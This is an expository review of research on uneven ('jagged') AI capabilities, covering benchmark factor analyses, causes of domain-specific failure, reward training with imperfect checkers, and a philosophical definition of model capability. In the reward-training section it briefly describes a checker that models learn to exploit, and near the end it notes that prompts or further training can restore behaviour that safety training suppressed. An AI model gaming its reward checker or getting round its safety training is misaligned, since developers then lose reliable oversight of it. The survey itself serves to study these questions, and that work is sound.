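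Researchers have tried to remove this effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted scores on a leaderboard of open models for model size. Zhu reports that this lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, because developers mostly don't publish the sizes of the strongest models. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the first factor's share of the variance benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points.

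Krakauer split the models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Because the later group is so small, this is very weak evidence of a decline.

Based on all three results, someone choosing between current models should expect their scores to agree less across domains than the headline correlations suggest, though nobody has measured precisely how much less.

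### Weaknesses particular to one model

A general factor only loosely limits how far a single model can stray from the common pattern. The lowest loading in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis is about 0.76, so the factor leaves roughly 42% of the variance on that benchmark unexplained. If the models' scores there have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{1 - 0.76^2} \approx 13$ points. If these deviations are roughly normal, about one model in twenty will score more than 25 points above or below its expected score. A model expected to get 70% could plausibly get 45%.

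Zhu measured such errors by predicting each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. Summarising them with three factors instead raised this to 81% and cut the error to 0.43. The improvement is small but statistically clear with linear prediction methods, and it also appeared for most of the other benchmarks. With tree-based methods, which predicted less well overall, the average did better than the three factors.

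Burnham's second component gives some idea of what the general factor misses. It has positive weights on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. He named it "Claudiness" because the five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five that ranked lowest were all from OpenAI.

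The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, but other work gives it some support. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second component, with Claude models in four of the top five places and competition mathematics at the opposite end. Web-search tasks were at the opposite end too, which fits Burnham's description less well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat the index's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short of them on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues used data from Epoch AI, as Burnham did, so their result isn't a separate confirmation.

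Epoch AI now also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only that domain's benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

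Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), from May, reports that Claude models have scored above their general index in software across most generations, and below it in mathematics. The maths gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point. (For scale, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the general index.)

This is a weakness relative to other models, so a Claude model could have it while getting most maths questions right. The domain scores also cannot show a domain in which all models lag, because Epoch AI scales each score to rise at the same pace as the general index. A model that failed nearly everything in a domain would have no score there, because Epoch AI gives a domain score only to models that get between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks.

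### One ability or many?

Burnham offers two explanations for why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work to improve, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all.

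In the deep world, a domain that lags should catch up as models get better in general. In the contingent world, it would improve only if somebody worked on it, so a domain that no developer noticed or cared about could stay weak for years.

Burnham admits that benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence, although such training might generalise well.

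He suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and was not in models' training data. If its scores followed the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which leading models do badly, which biases the choice of tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues report a result that resembles such a test. They gave models picture puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with a missing cell to work out. Accuracy on these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. However, they tested ten models in total, and even if the correlation used all ten, its 95% interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68. The puzzles also come from an existing dataset that may have been in the models' training data. Scores on their full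 set of tests, which adds text puzzles, a search game and a card-sorting task, had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average.

### When a factor analysis can be trusted

The ADeLe Team argue that factor analysis gives meaningful capabilities only when the population is stable and the tests are diverse, conditions that are much easier to meet with people than with AI systems. The structure of human abilities changes very little over time, while developers replace the population of models every few months. Psychologists also took decades to assemble a diverse set of tests. Collections of AI benchmarks can have large gaps. The general pool for Epoch AI's index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a cybersecurity score.

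Studies of language models have found three factors, one factor and two components, which the team cite as evidence that AI research doesn't meet these conditions. Changing populations and narrow tests probably explain part of this disagreement, and so does the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Zhu cites a study that used a permissive rule and found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

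The team go too far when they also call it inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their capabilities are jagged. A single ability produces high scores in some domains and low scores in others when the benchmarks differ in difficulty. A strict one-factor account does rule out two models with the same general ability but different profiles, such as a Claude model that is better at software and a rival that is better at mathematics.

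Their objections to the ECI itself are that it has only one dimension and that its scale depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Ho and colleagues concede the first point, writing that the assumption that one number captures capability is "of course not the case", but they defend the index because it works, explaining 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

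Zeng and Papailiopoulos can make the same defence with a harder test, in which they predicted the scores of 27 models using only five scores from each model and data from models released earlier. The median error was 4.8 points. In a separate test, when two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, the predictions put them in the right order 92% of the time. A one- or two-number summary is often good enough for comparing models on established benchmarks.

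The method is much less useful for finding a weak domain. A median gives little information about the largest errors, and the typical error varied about fortyfold between the easiest and the hardest model to predict. The method is unreliable for a model whose profile resembles no other in the data, which is the case that matters most here. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that running a benchmark "can still show where a model fails". Their predictions also depend on an offset for each benchmark, which comes from testing other models on it. A domain that nobody has tested has no offset, and a model's scores elsewhere cannot replace it.

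## Why does a model fail in one domain and succeed in others?

At least five things can make a model fail in one domain while it succeeds in others. They produce different kinds of errors, so the pattern of wrong answers is a clue to the cause.

| Cause | Expected errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Thin training data | Scattered guesses, or systematic errors carried over from a more familiar domain | More data, reference material or tools |
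| A rule that holds elsewhere and breaks here | Systematic, in the direction the rule gives | Training examples in which the rule fails |
| Facts that have changed since training | Systematic: the old answer | Web search or retraining |
| An input format that loses needed information | Systematic: the same answer to inputs that differ only in the lost detail | A different input format |
| Wrong labels or feedback | Random mistakes in the labels mostly slow learning; consistent ones produce systematic error | Better labels and checks |

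The middle column is mostly inferred from the mechanisms, because most studies of these causes report accuracy but not whether the model repeats the same wrong answers across runs.

### Thin training data

A model that has seen few examples of a task has less to generalise from. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested for this effect by setting 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five deliberately strange programming languages that hardly anyone uses. They include Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but none solved more than nine in any of the five strange languages.

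These languages are also hard by design, so the scores don't isolate the effect of scarce data. Befunge-98 has 86 tagged projects, far fewer than Brainfuck, yet the best score on it was higher (11% against 6%).

The result also depends heavily on the tools and the number of attempts a model is given. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models run their programs and submit each solution up to three times. GPT-5.4 had solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems when it had to write each program in one go. With these tools it solved 29 by writing Brainfuck directly, and 79 when it could write a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. A strong model can therefore sometimes use a domain it is good at to solve problems in one it is bad at. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved only four problems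 with the same tools.

### Broken rules and outdated facts

When a rule works nearly everywhere, learning the exceptions does little to improve a model's training score. The leap-year program is the simplest example, and KataGo's overrating of encircled groups probably has a similar cause. Giving a model more information doesn't always help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that see only the current subproblem with models that see all the preceding work, and finds that seeing the preceding work can make a wrong rule easier to learn than the right one.

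A model can treat familiar associations as rules. *Caliper* (2026) measured how much models rely on remembered links between words when they answer questions about cause and effect. The effect was 21 points in stories about vaccines and 12 points in stories about smoking, where the real-world link is well known, but it was reversed in stories about water. A model that relies on these links will do well when a story matches common knowledge and make predictable mistakes when it doesn't.

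Outdated facts produce predictable errors. If a tax rate changes after a model's training ends, the model will tend to give the old rate every time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) points out that current models need retraining on massive datasets to absorb new information. Web search avoids the problem if the model uses it and finds a current page.

### Information that is lost or goes unused

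Suppose that two inputs need different answers but look identical once the model's input stage has processed them. The model must then respond to both in the same way. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its probabilities of answering each correctly,

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.$$

If a model's early stages represent two inputs identically but the inputs need different answers, the model's average accuracy on the pair is at most 50%, and its most common answer is wrong for at least one of them. Training only the later stages cannot change this.

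Tokenization does not fully explain why language models, until recently, miscounted the letters in "strawberry", a well-known failure recounted in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual explanation is that tokens hide the letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) concludes that tokens need not lose this information, because a model could learn how many times each letter occurs in each token and add up the counts. In *CharBench* (2025), models averaged 50.3% on letter-level tasks, and counting errors depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the word was split. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several open models represent letters well in their early layers but often fail to pass the information on to later ones.

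*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites tests with mazes and maps in which text-only models did better than models that received the same information as a picture. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) gives one explanation, that common image encoders discard fine spatial detail before any reasoning begins. *Sophon* (2026) reports evidence against this explanation for its own spatial tasks. Simple classifiers could read directions from the encoders' internal states with 83–85% accuracy, and the information was still present at the point where the model produces its answer. Yet the models answered no better than chance. Further training could fix the problem without changing the encoder.

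### The two-layer experiment

In a large model, it is hard to know which intermediate results a task needs, let alone whether the model computes them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) therefore studies very small networks, with about 40,000 parameters each, trained on an invented game with known rules.

In each round, the network sees four records, each putting a weight in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1. The board is low if that total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities (½, ¼, ¼) when the mode is off and (¼, ¼, ½) when it is on. The network has to predict these probabilities,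 and in the basic version the totals never appear in its training.

After training the network, Tsiokos used simple classifiers called probes to identify the total for each of five slots from the network's internal state. On new boards, the probes identified slot 1's total correctly 97–98% of the time. For the other four slots, whose totals don't affect the prediction, probe accuracy fell from about 30% before the network was trained to 5–10% afterward. In a different version of the game where all five totals were relevant, the probes could identify every total.

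The networks' average error was tiny, at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that ignores earlier rounds. But on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed as a test, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25. That is exactly the distance between the two modes:

$$\tfrac12\left(\left|\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right| + \left|\tfrac14-\tfrac14\right| + \left|\tfrac14-\tfrac12\right|\right) = \tfrac14.$$

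The networks were about as wrong as if they had used the opposite mode. In a later round of training, three networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards. More than 90% of these errors were on boards within one unit of a cutoff, although fewer than 4% of all boards are that close.

Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time, with three networks per condition:

- Feeding a network's own learned totals into its prediction cut misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39.
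- Networks that received the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible value had its own input, but 317, 121 and 10 when the totals came as plain numbers.
- A separate network computed the totals correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences within a slot. After a single training step aimed only at the prediction, it was right on 393, 5 and 518 of them.

A shortage of training data can't explain these differences, because the compared networks had matching training data. Performance in a domain also depends on how and in what form information reaches the prediction, and whether that information survives further training.

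Much remains unexplained. Tsiokos closely examined 162 test sequences, and 42 exceeded the error limit. Twenty of those coincided with a misread board and three with a fault in carrying information between rounds, but the other 19 have no explanation. Some networks also failed the tests when they received exact totals. The experiment used only tiny networks and one family of games, and nobody has tested whether large models develop weak spots in the same way.

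### Wrong labels

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random and consistent mistakes in training data. Each maths problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then divided the probability a model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and all the wrong ones that could have been generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in the data would score 50%.

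A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59% of pairs when the errors were random, but in 49% when they followed a consistent false rule. The contrast was similar at 3 billion parameters. When solutions based on the false rule outnumbered correct ones four to one, the models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. A model could therefore learn a common misconception from its training text, even though scattered mistakes partly cancel out. In at least one exception, models partly filtered out a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each solution.

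Bad labels in one domain can affect a model's behavior in others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, learned from 1,000 medical examples to prefer harmful answers. It then also preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal examples.

### Why reward training favours checkable answers

Much recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version of this method, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ (1 if it passes, 0 if it fails) gets the weight

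$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at the same problem and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A domain with no way to check answers supplies no $r_i$, so nothing in this stage of training corrects errors there directly. An uneven profile would then reflect which domains developers can check and choose to work on, as in the "contingent" account of the general factor. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, develop a mathematical theory of such unequal training effort, but they report no experiments.

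Imperfect checks also work less well in some domains. In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use the quantity

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. If the checker's mistakes are random, the learning signal shrinks in proportion to $J$. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. An AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. Rule-based checkers recognise 86–93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science, where $J$ therefore cannot exceed 0.58.

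Random mistakes by the checker that rewards a model's answers during training do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter model that improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 76%. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% for a correct checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that a checker's overall error rate doesn't predict these outcomes.

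In medicine and open-ended writing, AI judges with a list of criteria often grade the model's answers. If a judge makes the same mistake as the model, it will reward the mistake, and training will make it more common. Adding more judges may not help much, because their mistakes overlap.

A systematic error can survive even a perfect checker. If all attempts at a problem fail, every $r_i$ is 0 and so is every $A_i$, which means that the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a success probability $p$, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

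$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 99% when $p = 0.5$ but only 8% when $p = 0.01$. So reward training is much better at making a model consistent on problems it sometimes solves than at removing an error it nearly always makes.

Some errors persist even when the model can do better. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) traces many failures to a small set of phrases that continue to cause mistakes throughout reward training. For nearly half of the questions with a failed attempt, another attempt succeeded. Adding a small collection of texts containing those phrases before reward training raised scores by up to 2.4 points.

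### Can later training close a gap?

Developers often train models in stages: pretraining on a very large body of text, mid-training on a more selective mixture, fine-tuning on example answers, and reward training. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can make up for a domain's small share of the mid-training data. They mid-trained 24 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on a different mixture of five domains: ciphers, invented arithmetic operations, formal logic, counterfactual reasoning and puzzles. They then fine-tuned each copy, using more examples for the domains that had made up less of its mid-training data.

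This raised accuracy in 116 of 120 cases (24 models times five domains), by 4.3 points on average. Each model has ten pairs of domains, which makes 240 accuracy gaps. None shrank by five points, and only 30 shrank by 10% of their size. Fine-tuning every model with the same mixture had almost the same effect, with no gaps shrinking by five points and 32 shrinking by 10%. If the same gains had been distributed at random, about 14 gaps would have shrunk by five points and about 78 by 10%.

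The formula for allocating the extra examples could narrow a gap by at most about seven points, which makes the zero less striking. A stronger version closed 12 of the 60 gaps it was tested on, but the average gain fell from 4.3 to 2.3 points. Many of the gaps also had little to do with the data mixture. After mid-training, a model that received equal shares of all five domains scored 81% on counterfactual reasoning and 12.5% on puzzles. After all the later stages, it averaged 66% overall but still got only 28% of the puzzles right.

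Fine-tuning repaired some of the worst damage. Mid-training on a mixture with no examples of the invented operations lowered accuracy on them from 60% to 33%. After ordinary fine-tuning, that model scored 94%, compared with 89% for a model that had skipped mid-training. Xu and Zheng found that a small, fixed amount of corrective training left most gaps in place, but they decline to conclude that later training can't close those gaps.

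### Do truths about values give models less help?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome flaws in their training data because truths form a connected web, whereas lies are "kind of disconnected". Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this help is weaker in normative domains, such as ethics and politics, which concern what is valuable and what people ought to do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

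1. Where truths are consistent and support one another, a model can in principle use some of them to infer missing truths and correct false claims.
2. Normative truths fit together less well.
3. Models will therefore get less of this help in normative domains.
4. So models will find it harder to go beyond their training data there.

The first premise is plausible in principle. A model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris without reading it. Krestnikov's results only partly support the premise, because small models favoured correct solutions over random errors but not over most consistent false rules. Queloz accepts that current models probably use such connections between truths only to a limited extent. If so, their absence from ethics can explain only a limited part of any weakness models now have there.

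The second premise depends on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that they conflict, and that no common scale measures them all. For example, honesty may give someone a reason to tell a friend a painful truth, and kindness may give them a reason to stay silent. Whichever reason wins, the other still counts, and Queloz takes the regret people feel afterwards as a sign of this. Utilitarians disagree because they think all values reduce to one, such as well-being. Kantians hold that real moral duties never conflict.

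If pluralism is right, there is no general rule for weighing honesty against kindness, but "honesty favours telling her" and "kindness favours silence" still don't contradict each other. A good deal of structure can remain without such a rule. For example, if a false promise is wrong because it deceives, that is also a reason against other deceptions. Some philosophers of science, such as Nancy Cartwright, see science as a patchwork too. Queloz replies that scientific theories still describe a single material world, while nothing comparable unifies values.

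The third premise seems right if the first two are, but the conclusion also requires that models have no other source of help that makes up the difference. People write a great deal about what one ought to do, so a model's training data may include many similar cases, and the model may need fewer inferences. Queloz cites a study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and more correct than that of The New York Times's ethics columnist, although such ratings measure approval rather than truth. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a reward model's preference for harmful answers spread from medicine to law, so models can evidently carry evaluations across domains, at least where the issue is plain harm and not a conflict between values.

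A direct test would be to remove geographical facts and comparable, widely shared moral judgements from the training data, then see which the model recovers better. But the hard conflicts at the centre of Queloz's argument have no agreed answers, so it's unclear what accuracy would mean for them.

### The "cognitive dark matter" hypothesis

Mineault and colleagues think AI progresses quickly where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Text records what people say and do but very little of the thinking behind it. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, and they list six: monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, learning throughout life, finding new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. They propose training models on data that reveals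 these processes, such as eye movements, people thinking aloud, and brain recordings.

One paper hypothesizes that models fail in some domains because data about thought processes is missing. The evidence so far is suggestive. In one test, three late-2025 models were asked to build an app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote working software, but it often contained illegal positions that a chess library already in the program could have caught. The paper also reviews 37 benchmarks from three model launches and finds that few required the functions it lists. It calculates that models' success rates still fall faster than people's as tasks get longer, and that the shape of this decline has not changed since GPT-4. All of this would be expected if the hypothesis were true, but none of it shows that missing data is the cause. Since GPT-4, the length of task that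 models complete half the time has grown from four minutes to 16 hours.

Evidence against the hypothesis would include an experiment in which the proposed data improved the six functions no more than an equal amount of ordinary data did. (Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone.) It would also include rapid improvement in these functions through ordinary training. The two configurations of Gemini 4 that rarely give a wrong answer when they can't give the right one may be an example, if ordinary training produced them.

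The Go program KataGo is evidence against the wider claim that weaknesses come from scarce data and poor tests. It learned from an enormous number of games against itself, each with an exact score, and still developed a serious weakness in handling encirclements. The claim could still hold if encirclements were rare in those games, but the cause would then be too little data about one kind of position, which is a much more ordinary explanation than missing data about human thought.

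## What is it for a model to have a capability?

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 solved almost no Brainfuck problems in one go, but nearly all when it could use Python to generate the code. Whether GPT-5.4 can program in Brainfuck therefore depends on what "can" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that "a model can do X" means that, under some background conditions, the model reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X.

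### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence (its underlying capacity) from its performance (what it does on a particular occasion). The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates it with one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The paper defines a language model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, which doesn't assume that models know things as people do.

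Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked the models to choose the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. The models often did better with the second method, so a model can apparently track grammar and still do badly when asked about it.

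Official definitions tend not to address this problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can carry out and how well it does them, but doesn't explain what "can" means. An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), does point out that researchers observe only a system's behaviour in particular contexts and form an impression of its capabilities from that.

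### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin start with the simplest possible test, which is to give a model one task under one set of conditions and credit it with the capability if it succeeds. They explain the flaw in this test by asking whether an imaginary man, Kevin, can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

Having a capability requires some reliability. If Kevin correctly identifies one forged vase, he may just have been lucky, so an evaluator needs to test him on a range of vases. An imaginary model called UNIFORM shows why models need to be reliable too. It ignores the question and picks every piece of text at random, so it has some chance of producing any answer that a strong language model could give, but it has very few capabilities. How reliable a model has to be depends on the capability. For a harmful one, such as writing hate speech, a single success may be a concern.

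Kevin may also fail because the light is poor or something distracts him. He still has the ability in those cases, so a definition has to separate having an ability from showing it. For a language model, the equivalent conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing each next token, and the way the software splits text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin count all of these as background conditions and identify the model with its architecture and parameters alone. They make an exception for very complex surrounding software, which they would treat as creating a new model. GPT-5.4 with its Python tools might be a borderline case.

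These two requirements suggest that a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of conditions. Although Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners understand capabilities this way, they find this definition too generous. Kevin could sort every vase correctly because he had memorised the collection, or because he was separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where all the worn ones happen to be fake. Their last requirement is therefore that success must not be a coincidence.

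Models have succeeded on tests both by using shortcuts and by memorising the data. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to defeat those shortcuts. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard dataset about cause and effect.

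### The definition and the perturbation test

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin borrow from a long tradition in philosophy that analyses "she can do it" as "she would do it if she tried". They say that a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X. The word is a convenience and implies no will or intention. With $\tau$ as the threshold for reliability, which they leave open, one can write the definition as

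$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt at } X,\ B) \ge \tau \ \text{ for some } B,$$

where $B$ is a set of background conditions and the probability is over tasks of type X.

One way to test whether a model is attempting a task is to change the input, because a good explanation of its output should also predict what it would have answered to a different input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" An output that passes both checks counts as an attempt at addition.

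A right answer to 23 + 34 is not always evidence that the model can add. If the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it fails the first check. If the user instead tells it to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, the model may answer 57, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will probably change the answer, which fails the second check.

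A model can attempt a problem and fail. For example, a model that adds without carrying would answer 51 to 27 + 34, when the correct answer is 61. It would answer 52 if 27 became 28, and still 51 if only the wording changed. Its answer therefore passes both checks for an attempt, and because the answer is wrong, it is evidence against the model having the capability.

Erratic mistakes are a bigger problem for the test. If a wrong answer changes with the wording of the question, it fails the second check and the evaluator discards it. Imagine a model that adds correctly on 60% of questions, however they are worded, and on the rest gives a different wrong answer for each wording. The evaluator would keep only the 60% and calculate a perfect success rate. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by advising more caution when there are fewer attempts. They also say that theirs is only one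 possible test. An evaluator using it should at least report what share of the outputs they discarded.

They acknowledge that the test has other limits. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the right output, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test can't distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same behaviour, and it may be unclear how much a memorised question must be reworded before a model can't answer it from memory. For such cases they suggest examining the model's internal computations.

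### Running the evaluation

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Decide which tasks and what standard of success represent the capability, and generate many tasks.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions and run every task under each of them.
3. Apply a test for attempts, fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
4. Credit the model with the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining tasks under at least one set of conditions. If there is no such set, the model lacks the capability.

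Nobody can try every prompt, so a negative result in the last step covers only the conditions the evaluator tried. A positive result can overstate the model's ability, because the best of many prompts can look good by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 85% with each of 20 prompts, the threshold is 90%, and the evaluator runs a separate set of 50 tasks with each prompt. Any one prompt has a 22% chance of reaching the threshold, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 99%. Retesting the winning prompt on new tasks would correct for this.

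The first step raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. If Kevin sees only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence about Ming forgeries only as far as the two kinds of vase are alike. According to Harding and Sharadin, a valid test should look like a good match for the capability, agree with other tests of it, and differ enough from tests of other capabilities. It should also have ecological validity, meaning that its tasks resemble those the model will meet in use.

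Many benchmarks fall short of this standard. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing, and over a quarter included items chosen for convenience.

### An invented case from inheritance law

A model might answer 950 of the 1,000 questions on a law exam correctly, but only four of the 20 about inheritance in one country. In that country, children are entitled to half the estate between them, whatever the will says. The model usually follows the will instead. If a widow with two children leaves her entire estate of 300,000 to a charity, each child should get 75,000, but the model answers that the charity gets everything.

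Whether that answer counts as an attempt to apply the country's law depends on which checks the evaluator runs. If the evaluator raises the estate to 400,000, the model's answer changes, and if the evaluator only rewords the question, it doesn't, so by those checks the answer is a failed attempt to apply the law. But if the evaluator removes the children from the story, the right answer changes and the model's answer stays the same. The answer then looks like an attempt to follow the will instead, and the procedure would discard it.

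The evaluator's choice of changes can therefore determine whether the same systematic error counts against the capability or is excluded from the evaluation. This is a serious gap, because a model's errors in a weak domain can come from a rule that works well elsewhere. It might be more workable to discard only outputs with a plainly different aim, such as refusals and copied answers.

If the evaluator does count the model's answers as attempts, the verdict depends on the capability and the conditions. The table uses invented results and a threshold of 90%. (Twenty questions would be too few to establish that level of reliability in a real test.)

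| Capability | Conditions | Right answers | Verdict if no other conditions are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions like those on the exam | Question only | 95% | Has it |
| Answering this country's inheritance questions | Question only | 20% | Lacks it |
| Answering this country's inheritance questions | The best prompt that does not state the law | 50% | Lacks it |
| Answering this country's inheritance questions | The inheritance statute in the prompt | 95% | Has it |
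| Recalling this country's inheritance rules | The best prompt that does not state the law | 50% | Lacks it |

The model is the same in every row. If the evaluator allows all of these conditions, the model can answer the country's inheritance questions, because succeeding under one set of them is enough. It still can't recall the rules, since answering from a prompt that states them doesn't require recall.

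The framework in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which is for models that process images as well as text, would separate these results in a similar way. It defines a model's capability on a task as its probability of success when an evaluator controls the prerequisites, the earlier results on which the task depends. "Natural" capability is the success rate when the evaluator supplies no prerequisites, "intrinsic" capability is the rate with correct ones, and "resilience" is the rate with false ones. If the legal rule is the prerequisite here, natural capability is 20% and intrinsic capability is 95%, so the model's difficulty is knowing the rule rather than applying it. To measure resilience, the evaluator could supply a false statute that gives the children a third.

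### Filters, refusals and supplied answers

Suppose a filter blocks every harmful output from a model before users see it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but that the model and filter together lack it. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a glass that is still fragile inside a protective box. An evaluator therefore has to say whether a test concerns the model alone or the model with its filter.

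The definition is harder to apply to a model that never attempts a task. Developers often train models on human ratings to stop them from producing harmful content. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and has little effect on how well it performs when it does. As evidence, they note that certain prompts, or a little further training, can bring the behaviour back.

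But the training might work so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt. Most people would probably then say that the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. The conditional probability in the formula above would be undefined, because there would be no attempts to calculate it from. Harding and Sharadin concede that this case is a problem for their account.

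They suggest an amendment from work by Mandelkern and colleagues on human abilities. It requires that some action be practically available to the agent and that trying this action would typically lead to X. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it, so the ability would fade gradually as the relevant outputs became less likely. It is also indirect evidence that the original model had the ability if developers can restore the behaviour with very little training.

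Refusals affect ordinary tests too. A model that declines every question about drug doses scores zero on them, but that score isn't evidence that it would get the doses wrong if it answered.

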